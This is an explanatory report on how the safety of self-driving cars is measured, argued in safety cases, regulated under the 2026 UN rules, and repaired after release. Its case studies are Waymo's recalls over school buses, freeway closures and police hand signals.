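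Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence can carry over from an old version to a new one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the 95% claim above. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor had a 90% belief in the old version's safety but has only a weaker, indirect belief about the new one.

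With a large fleet, analysts can detect some kinds of deterioration quickly. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week and have about 11 injury crashes every four weeks. If an update doubled that rate, they would have about 21, and analysts would probably notice. But crashes causing serious injury or death have happened only about once per 23 weeks of driving at this pace. If an update doubled only these crashes, the change could go unnoticed in the totals for more than four years, although investigators might well find the cause after the first crash.

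Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, tried to model improvement instead of assuming a constant rate. They fitted software reliability-growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over, and proposed the models as an aid for planning tests. The 2020 paper argues against basing safety decisions on such trends. A team could halve its disengagements by fixing frequent, harmless hesitations while leaving a rare, deadly mistake unfixed.

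### A rare hazard inside a good average

Suppose Waymo's software had a flaw that killed somebody once every 100 million miles. Over 271 million miles, the flaw would add about three crashes to the 183 with injuries. Chance alone could make that total vary by about 27 in either direction, so the flaw would be undetectable in the injury rate. Yet it would cause almost as many deaths per mile as human drivers cause nationally. A car can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do and still be no safer in terms of deaths.

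A flaw that appears only in certain conditions is even easier to miss. If only one mile in 1,000 is foggy, a car's crash rate in fog could be 50 times its normal rate while its overall rate rose by only 5%. Breaking the results down by condition would help, but each group would contain fewer crashes.

Crash totals also leave out some events. To match the police data, Waymo includes only crashes in which something touched its own car. If a robotaxi stopped suddenly and two other cars swerved into each other, the comparison would not include that crash. According to Infobae, Koopman has argued that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations and play down rare situations and traffic jams.

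Engineers can count events that could lead to injuries, which lets them look for a hazard before it hurts anyone. Suppose one in 5,000 illegal passes of a stopped school bus would hit a child. A fleet could make 50 illegal passes with only a 1% chance of hitting a child, but engineers who looked for illegal passes would have 50 examples. They would need the one-in-5,000 figure to estimate injuries from these examples, but not to decide that the car should stop for the bus.

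### Simulated miles

Simulation seems to offer a way around the shortage of road miles. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven more than 20 million on the road. If 10 billion simulated miles counted like real ones and included no deaths, the formula would put the death rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, less than a thirtieth of the human rate.

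But simulated miles only test for hazards that the simulator can produce. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it leaves out a hazard that would make the real car unacceptably dangerous, such as spray that hides a motorcycle from both camera and lidar. Driving another 10 billion simulated miles doesn't change that 10%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* accepts simulation for testing a complete system where engineers are highly confident that the simulation is realistic, and notes that autonomous vehicles are especially difficult because they constantly interact with varied surroundings.

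Engineers can check a simulator's realism by recreating real drives in it and comparing the results. For braking, they might measure stopping distances on a wet test track and see whether the simulated car stops in the same distance. Perception is harder to check. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 10,000 real pedestrians, and also misses 100 when engineers recreate the same scenes in a simulator. The miss rates match, but if only ten of the missed pedestrians are the same, the other 90 simulated misses are pedestrians the detector caught in the real drives. Engineers who used the simulator to find and fix weaknesses would then spend much of their time on problems that don't occur on the road.

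Simulation results also depend on how the simulation models other people's behaviour. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% in the role of the other driver. The first result is plausible because a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights doesn't start the crashes that reckless drivers start. The second depends more on the simulation, because the other driver might have reacted differently to a car that braked or steered earlier.

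Simulation is most convincing when it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Before entering a new city, a company could use its simulator to predict how often its cars will brake hard for cyclists per 1,000 miles, then measure the actual rate with safety drivers on board. If the prediction is four and the actual rate is twelve, the simulator is missing something about the city's cyclists. If the prediction is right, engineers have a reason to trust the simulator for similar encounters, but not for situations such as a flood or a collapsed power line.

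The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles require makers that rely on simulation to show that their tools are credible. Checking a simulator also requires data from outside it. This is especially important for Waymo, because its simulator and driving software derive from the same underlying model. If that model has never learned how a child runs after a ball, the simulated children may not do it, and the simulated car would never have to brake for a child chasing a ball.

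## Writing and judging the safety case

A safety case combines hazard analyses, test results and driving records into one argument that a car is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear operators were among the first to write such cases. After a fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain also required them for offshore oil and gas installations. Developers of self-driving cars have adopted the method because no standard test covers everything their cars have to do.

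### From claim to evidence

A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car can stop from 50 km/h within 14 metres on a dry road". *Evidence* is a measurement, analysis or record that bears on the claim, such as the results of 200 braking tests. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. An *assumption* is something the argument relies on but does not prove, such as tyres in good condition. Developers usually break a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence.

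In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe how to set reliability requirements for a vehicle's learned components. They start with an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, then work out how often a learned component is allowed to be wrong using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harmful event back to its possible causes and gives each a probability. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a definitive way to set such requirements.

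Suppose a developer claims that its car does not strike pedestrians at an unreasonable rate. Nobody can test this claim until someone defines an unreasonable rate. The developer and the assessor agree on a limit of one pedestrian struck per 10 million miles, less than a third of the rate of pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark. They count an encounter whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path or about to enter it. They call the detector "late" if it has not reported a visible pedestrian by the time the car is 25 metres away. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 21 metres to stop if it responds in half a second.

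| Claim | Argument | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car strikes at most one pedestrian in 10 million miles | The developer and assessor accept this rate as reasonable | The car stays on city streets with limits up to 50 km/h |
| It strikes a pedestrian in at most 10 of every million encounters | 10 million miles contain 100,000 encounters | There is one encounter per 100 miles |
| Late detection causes at most 5 of these 10 collisions | The fault tree allots 3 to prediction and planning, 1 to breakdowns and 1 to people who appear too late for the car to stop | The tree includes every important cause |
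| The detector is late in at most 100 of every million encounters | A separate lidar-based braking system prevents 95% of the collisions that late detections would cause | The lidar system works when the detector is late |

The evidence for the last claim is a test on 50,000 recorded encounters that the developers had not used in training. The detector was late in one of them. The best estimate is 20 late detections per million encounters, and the developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 95 per million. That upper bound is just under the limit of 100, but several doubts remain.

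One is whether the test conditions resemble those in service. Dong and colleagues weight each kind of input by how often the system will meet it, using a distribution they call the operational profile. Suppose only 2,500 of the test encounters, including the one with the late detection, took place on rainy nights, but 15% of encounters in service will. The best estimate then triples to 60 per million. At 95% confidence, rainy nights alone could account for up to about 280 per million, nearly three times the limit. The developers would need either to collect thousands more recordings from rainy nights or to keep the cars off the road on such nights.

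Dong and colleagues also check how a classifier responds to slight variations of each test image, which gives a probability of misclassification per input. A developer would still have to show how often such mistakes last long enough to make a detection late.

The 95% figure for the lidar system is another weak point. If the system prevented only 80% of the collisions, late detections would cause 20 collisions per million encounters, twice the allowance for all causes. The test also includes only labelled pedestrians.

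### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and the people and infrastructure it relies on. It does not prescribe particular sensors or a driving test. Much of it lists topics that the case has to address. Some are compulsory, but the developer can leave out others by explaining why they don't apply. An assessor independent of the development team then checks the case.

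The standard also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the cars are on the road. For the fragment above, one indicator would be the proportion of late detections in which the lidar system braked in time. If it fell to 80%, the developer would know that the argument had failed even if the cars had not hit anybody.

UL 4600 gives little detail about how to assure a particular neural network. Researchers at the University of York published a method for this in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, each with a template for the argument and a list of documents to produce. For the pedestrian detector, they would work roughly as follows:

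1. The team describes the detector's role in the car and takes over the safety requirement from the system analysis, in this case at most 100 late detections per million encounters.
2. It translates this into requirements that it can measure on a network, such as how many images in a row the network may miss a person, and in what light and weather.
3. It specifies the data. They have to be relevant to the car's surroundings, complete, accurate and balanced, and the team keeps separate sets for training, internal tests and final verification.
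4. It trains the network and records why it chose this design and these settings.
5. People who did not train the network test it on the verification data, which the developers have not seen.
6. The team installs the network in the car, tests it there, and monitors whether the assumptions from the earlier stages still hold.

The third stage could reveal gaps such as the shortage of umbrellas in the earlier example, but AMLAS starts from a requirement that somebody else derived. If the fault tree left out a cause, a team could complete all six stages perfectly and still have an unsafe car. The method is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before release. A single network that turns camera images into steering commands has no separate pedestrian detector, so the developer would have nothing to test against the last claim in the table.

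### What outsiders can see

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient in normal driving, they are fail-safe when something breaks, they are resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, the company continuously improves them by finding and correcting safety problems, and the company is trustworthy. Each divides into more specific claims.

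Before its trucks began driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in 2025, Aurora also told investors how much of the work on these claims it had completed. Outsiders could therefore see what Aurora intended to prove and how much of that work it thought it had finished, but not the test results or the thresholds. A completion figure of 99% would mean little if the unfinished 1% included the claim about pedestrians. Waymo has described its method and publishes its crash data, but it has not released its full safety case.

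Companies have some good reasons not to publish a full safety case, since it would reveal trade secrets and expose the car's weaknesses to attackers. An assessor can read the case under a confidentiality agreement. But a company could publish its assumptions and indicators without giving away much of its technology, and these are the parts that a city or a fire department is best placed to check.

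### How an assessor finds a weak case

Assessors can't check every document behind a large safety case, so they need to know where weaknesses are likely.

The test log is a good place for an assessor to start, because a developer may have kept testing until the result was favourable. Suppose a network makes a late detection in 100 of every million encounters. It has about a 4% chance of passing a test that allows at most one late detection in 50,000 encounters. If the developer tests ten retrained versions that are no better, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 34%. A safety case that presents only the successful test looks the same as one based on a single attempt. The assessor therefore has to ask for every test the team ran, and for a fresh set of recordings if the team ran many tests.

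For each assumption, the assessor can ask who keeps it true and how the company would notice if it became false. The fragment assumes one encounter per 100 miles. If the operator sends the cars to a nightlife district with one every 20 miles, the same software could strike a pedestrian every 2 million miles instead of every 10 million. The people who choose the routes may never have read the safety case. Uber assumed that its operators were watching the road but rarely checked the recordings. Waymo's remote confirmations worked only when few cars needed them at once. British officials have proposed that UN rules might cover what a car must do when expected remote support is not provided, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of vehicle regulation documents.

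Some claims, such as "The car approaches pedestrians with appropriate caution", are too vague for any measurement to contradict. Fleet data could disprove a more specific claim, such as "The car passes within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 20 km/h in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters". Good indicators also give an earlier warning than collisions do. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have 40,000 encounters. At the limit in the fragment, it would have four late detections a week but only one resulting collision every five weeks.

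An indicator also has to be related to harm. The European Commission presented research in October 2026 that tested candidate indicators on recordings of ordinary driving, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead identified the crash about 88% of the time and the time to collision about 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. GlobalAutoRegs lists both results. They are promising for rear-end crashes, but a claim about pedestrians crossing the road would need a different indicator.

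### Leveson's criticism and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, criticised safety cases in a 2011 paper on their use in certification. She argued that people who set out to show that their system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away any evidence that it isn't. In hazard analysis, engineers traditionally look for ways the system could cause an accident instead. She also saw little evidence that safety cases had made industries safer.

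The best-known example of such a failure is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod fleet. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared the safety case, which missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. In his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had presented the work as complete although it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

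Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. The safety case then just documented what everyone already believed. A robotaxi company with a good record over a hundred million miles could easily make the same mistake, especially about a hazard too rare to have appeared in those miles.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, calling them "risk cases", and involving the people who operate the equipment more. Other defenders of the method want the writers to record *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false. "The detector is late in heavy spray, which also blinds the lidar" is a defeater for the fragment above. It gives the developer a reason to test the lidar system in spray, which a team looking only for supporting evidence would not have. Suppose the developer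 stages 200 late detections in spray and the lidar system brakes in time in only 170 (85%). The claim of 95% is then false in spray, and the developer has to improve the system or keep the car out of such conditions.

Independent challenge is the other usual answer, but the Nimrod programme's independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, supported BAE's work without having read its reports. Independence helps only if the assessor has enough time, full access and a reason to look for problems. An assessor whom the developer pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. These problems are stronger reasons to improve assessment than to abandon safety cases. A hazard analysis alone doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the people who write it can also overlook what they don't want to find.

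### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two largely identical sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. They cover cars, buses and goods vehicles at SAE level 3 and above. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without such approval. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. The United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement.

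The rules place four main duties on manufacturers.

- A manufacturer must have a safety management system, the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, for the whole life of the automated driving system. According to UN News, auditors have to check it.
- It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that these test environments are credible. A late change requires it to document what each simulator covers and where its limits lie, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).
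- It must write a safety case to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- It must monitor its vehicles after release, record safety-relevant data and report significant safety events to the authorities.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an approval authority reviews the safety case under the 1958 agreement, while a designated assessor may do so under the 1998 agreement. The assessor can also run confirmatory tests. One proposal for the official guidance would allow these tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. Another proposal is to judge the coverage of a manufacturer's tests by environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, because none of these is enough by itself.

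The reporting duty may have a gap. When a car can't continue, it has to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, and the manufacturer has to report a failure to reach it. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE reads the text as not requiring a report when a car reaches this condition but stops in an unsafe place. On this reading, many of the cars that stopped in traffic during the San Francisco power cut would not count as failures to reach the condition, though another reporting duty might cover them. The European Commission has since proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

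No. 185 is legally still a draft, although news reports described the rules as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. It will then bind the parties that have neither objected nor opted out, and a vehicle type approved in one of these countries can be sold in the others without a second approval. National traffic law still determines whether the car may drive there with nobody in charge.

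When countries accept each other's approvals, the quality of each approval authority matters. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements also applied to authorities that only accept another country's approval, and Britain's representative said they did not. A country could therefore admit cars without having anyone able to judge their safety cases. A manufacturer could also apply to the authority it expects to be least demanding.

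Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not bind anyone directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law, or to notify the forum if it finds it cannot. China's representative has said that the country's own regulation is based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

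The drafters are already working on a second phase. British officials have found that some requirements in No. 185 lack provisions for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. Japan wants the group to consider special provisions for end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a network's decision or find the root cause of a crash.

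### The United States and Britain

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a car before sale. As of May 2026, none of these standards covered how well an automated driving system drives. A driverless car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals therefore needs no federal approval, although some states require permits. NHTSA can investigate and order recalls once cars are on the road.

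Cars without manual controls may need an exemption from standards written for human drivers, and NHTSA has issued interim guidance on exemptions for commercial services. It also published 14 final rules in June 2026 to remove obsolete text from the standards and related regulations, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). In July, it began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and it plans to take comments until July 2027. The update may include a chapter on safety cases. American companies may therefore have to write a safety case to sell in Europe, while doing so is still voluntary in the United States.

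Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a car may legally count as self-driving. The government must publish safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. A company that runs cars with nobody in charge also needs a licence. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with passenger pilots earlier.

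The Act also makes it an offence for these companies to give false safety information or withhold information relevant to safety, and senior managers can be personally liable. This partly answers Leveson's criticism, because it gives a company a strong reason not to hide a test that contradicts its safety case. It doesn't give the company a strong reason to run such a test.

### Judging an argument or setting a test

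Japan's co-chair of the UN drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance metric.

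The main reason is that a practical test covers very little of what a car will meet. If a car passes 100 different track scenarios, an assessor can be 95% confident only that it fails fewer than about 3% of such scenarios. The detector in the fragment needed 50,000 encounters to support a limit of one late detection in 10,000. Once regulators publish the scenarios, developers can also train their networks to pass them.

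A fixed test gives the same result whoever runs it, whereas assessors may disagree about whether a safety case's argument is convincing. A British proposal for the guidance would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the careful-driver standard, either with a model of a reference driver or by judging the car's behaviour. Two manufacturers could then meet the same standard by different measures, and outsiders who can't read either safety case couldn't compare them. Fixed tests also suit American law better. Federal safety standards must be stated in objective terms so that manufacturers can certify their own cars, and it is hard to define a convincing argument in such terms.

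A regulator can use both fixed tests and a safety case. The European Union's approval rules, published on EUR-Lex, set parameters for traffic scenarios as well as criteria for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept. Fixed tests are most useful where everyone agrees on the right behaviour. For example, a car must stop for a school bus with its lights flashing, and it must not drive off after a collision while somebody may be underneath. If a car got one of these wrong half the time, ten trials would have a 99.9% chance of revealing it. A regulator could require cars to pass such tests before it reads the safety case, so that a persuasive argument could not excuse a failure. It would need to vary the details between tests, because a network that has learned to stop for a yellow bus may not stop for a white one.

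## Repairing the system after release

The 2004 taxonomy calls repair *fault removal*. Engineers diagnose a fault, correct it, and check that it is gone and that the correction has not introduced a new one. After release, they correct faults that have already caused errors and look for others before they cause any.

### Why a trained network is hard to repair

When a network misses people under umbrellas, developers add umbrella images and retrain it, which also changes weights that it uses to recognise everyone else. They cannot list what else the change affects, as programmers can when they change a hand-written rule. Suppose the old version missed 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 80. If the two versions have 50 misses in common, the update has fixed 50 cases and broken 30 that used to work. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these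 new mistakes *negative flips*. The average miss rate does not show them, so developers have to compare the two versions case by case.

Developers have to test whether retraining fixed the umbrella problem, because they can't confirm it by reading the new weights. If the network finds the person in all 300 umbrella images kept out of training, they can be 95% confident that it misses the person in fewer than 1% of similar images. They still know little about how it handles umbrellas that look different, such as a transparent one or one held low against the wind.

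Developers can sometimes avoid retraining the neural network by adding a written rule, correcting a map or keeping the cars out of the conditions where the problem occurs. These repairs are quicker than retraining and easier to check, but they leave the network's weakness in place for situations that the rule or map doesn't cover.

A change to one component can also disturb another that has not changed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) summarises this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Waymo's filing for a school-bus recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes an example. Its cars already had features for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the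 software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The older features had not caused this behaviour before the release. Waymo does not state whether the new method involved retraining, but a retrained predictor could have the same effect.

### From the first warning to the last car

A company first has to notice that something is wrong, for example through the safety performance indicators in its safety case. For the claim that the cars stay out of closed freeway lanes, the indicator could be the share of closures that the cars enter, with a limit of one in 10,000. The fleet of 4,000 cars in the earlier exposure example passes about 3,500 crewed closures a week, so at the limit it would enter about one every three weeks. At that rate, three or more entries would happen in one week by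 chance only about once in three and a half years, so the company could treat a week with three entries as an alarm.

The indicator needs information from outside the component it checks, because a car that does not recognise a closure can't record that it has entered one. Road agencies' schedules, police reports and passengers' complaints can supply this information. For school buses, cameras on the stop arms record vehicles that pass illegally. The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025 because of a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta on 22 September. Waymo's monitoring also found an event on that date, which the company later identified as the first known case of the fault.

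Staff then triage the incident by deciding how much harm it could have caused, whether other cars would behave the same way, and whether the fleet can keep running in the meantime. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault in October while investigating a rise in illegal passes. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction outside the normal update schedule.

A company can restrict its cars while it corrects a fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children usually board and leave buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its software fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service. A restriction would have interrupted service for a few hours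 each school day, but it would have worked even if Waymo had misdiagnosed the fault, which is the main reason to restrict first and repair afterwards.

Before release, the corrected software has to pass the test it previously failed and all the older tests. These *regression tests* can detect a new problem only if they check the right behaviour. Waymo's cars did stop or slow down for school buses, so the software would have passed a test that ended once the car had stopped.

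Companies then release the software to a few cars at a time. Suppose 40 cars receive it first and each makes 25 trips a day. A fault that affects one trip in 500 has an 86% chance of appearing on the first day. If one trip in 200 passes a closed freeway lane, a fault that affects one closure in 1,000 would take about 200 days to appear, on average. Waymo's August release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September. The first known event was on 22 September, so nearly four weeks of limited release had apparently not revealed the fault. Waymo distributed the correction between 5 and 17 November, so the last cars received it eight weeks after the first known event.

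### School buses after the repair

On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars, all of which already had the correction. It reported no collisions and 12 citations for illegally passing school buses. But the Austin school district had recorded another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the update was complete, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

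A later incident shows that the same behaviour can have a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

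The December recall had corrected how the car weighed blocking a bus against staying still. That correction may have worked here, because the car stopped and asked for help. A person then wrongly gave it permission to proceed, which in STPA terms was an unsafe control action. Retraining the predictor would not prevent another one. Waymo could require a second person to confirm the permission, or program the car to reject it while its own cameras still show an extended stop arm. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

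The incidents continued after January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that a car passed a bus in Austin on 25 March while children were boarding. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to investigate whether the recall remedy was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete. Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the problem.

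This majority does not by itself show that the correction failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the query. If there was one incident a week before the correction, and the correction cut that rate by 70%, there would be nine incidents before it and about 11 after, even though it had helped considerably. The fleet may also have passed more buses as its service grew. Outsiders would need the number of incidents and the number of buses the cars met to calculate the real change. NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the regulator's filing.

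Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues a ticket, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

### The freeway closures of 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. In 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes. Waymo's recall report for the spring incidents gives most of the dates up to June.

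| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car in Phoenix drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
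| 8 June | Its Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the cars, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 cars |

The 13 incursions in spring took at least two forms. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs that a ramp was closed. Waymo's first repair included better information about planned closures, which could help with that. In the Bay Area, the cars were already on the freeway and drove between the cones that separated the closed lane from theirs. Waymo gave two possible reasons, which may both have contributed: the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it had failed to recognise the construction zone.

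In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade says that in May his car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

The June update addressed both possible reasons. It improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority than other freeway hazards. It also made the car slow down when it might be in such a zone and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Slowing down was particularly useful because it could reduce the danger to workers even if the other changes failed to keep a car out. Waymo's report gives 25 June as the date of the return to freeways, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives July.

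Waymo then expanded its freeway service to Austin in September. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo's cars were still using freeways on 9 November, when the three further closed-lane incidents occurred.

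On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The department noted that this had happened despite the earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions after May. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

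Waymo stopped its freeway service in the other states too. The recall it filed on 19 November covers its whole driverless fleet, including cars with the newer, sixth-generation driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth generation. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim one.

Waymo points out that none of the recent closures led to a collision or an injury. It told Reuters that cars entered closed lanes under unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes the company as calling the recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving. Waymo still serves ordinary streets and tests on freeways with specialists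 behind the wheel.

The lack of collisions is weaker evidence of safety than Waymo's statement suggests. If none of the 24 reported incursions led to a collision, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 12% of such incursions would, so the danger to road workers could still be serious. Pausing in other states was a reasonable precaution, since the cars there run the same software, but the pause came only after the California order, not right after the incidents on 5 November.

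It is unclear how much the June update helped. The recall filings list 13 incursions over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the first period, and in the second it had more cars and drove on freeways in more cities. The number of incursions per closure may therefore have fallen substantially, even though the total hardly changed. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly. But the update did not reliably keep the cars out of closed lanes.

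### The officer behind the traffic

Waymo filed another recall on the same day for the same number of cars. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that led to it. On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and one signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

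The officer's instruction still applied while the officer was out of sight, so the car should have kept obeying it until somebody waved it on. Similarly, Uber's software in Tempe should have kept the pedestrian's earlier positions when it changed her classification. Engineers could write this part of the repair as a rule and check it by reading it. But the car also has to recognise the signal to go, which probably depends on a learned component. If it misses the signal, it will block the junction.

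The three repairs took different courses.

| | School buses | Freeway closures | Hand signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event in the recall filing | 22 September 2025 | 11 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| Restriction before the update | None; Waymo declined a request to stop during school pick-up and drop-off | Freeway driving limited after the April events and again from 19 May | None reported |
| Update complete | 17 November 2025 | 29 June 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
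| Reported afterwards | More illegal passes, from at least two causes or one that remains unknown | 11 new incidents | Nothing by the end of November |

The correction reached every car six months after the hand-signal crash. The public filing was delayed partly because Waymo and NHTSA were discussing how robotaxis should handle officers directing traffic. By the end of November, the update had been complete for only three and a half weeks, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it works.

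### How many closures a repaired car has to pass

Suppose a car wrongly enters one closure in 1,000, and its developers want to show that a new version does better. By the same formula as for miles without a death, the new version must pass about 3,000 closures without a mistake to show this with 95% confidence. If it makes one mistake, the test must cover about 4,700 closures in total.

Passing this test doesn't mean that the fault has gone, because a partly repaired car can pass it too.

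| True error rate of the new version | Chance of 3,000 closures without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (no improvement) | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |

Beating the old rate may also be too low a standard. In the example fleet, an error rate just below one in 1,000 would allow nearly 184 incursions a year. If the company wanted no more than one a year, it would need about 550,000 closures without an error, which would take the whole fleet three years to pass.

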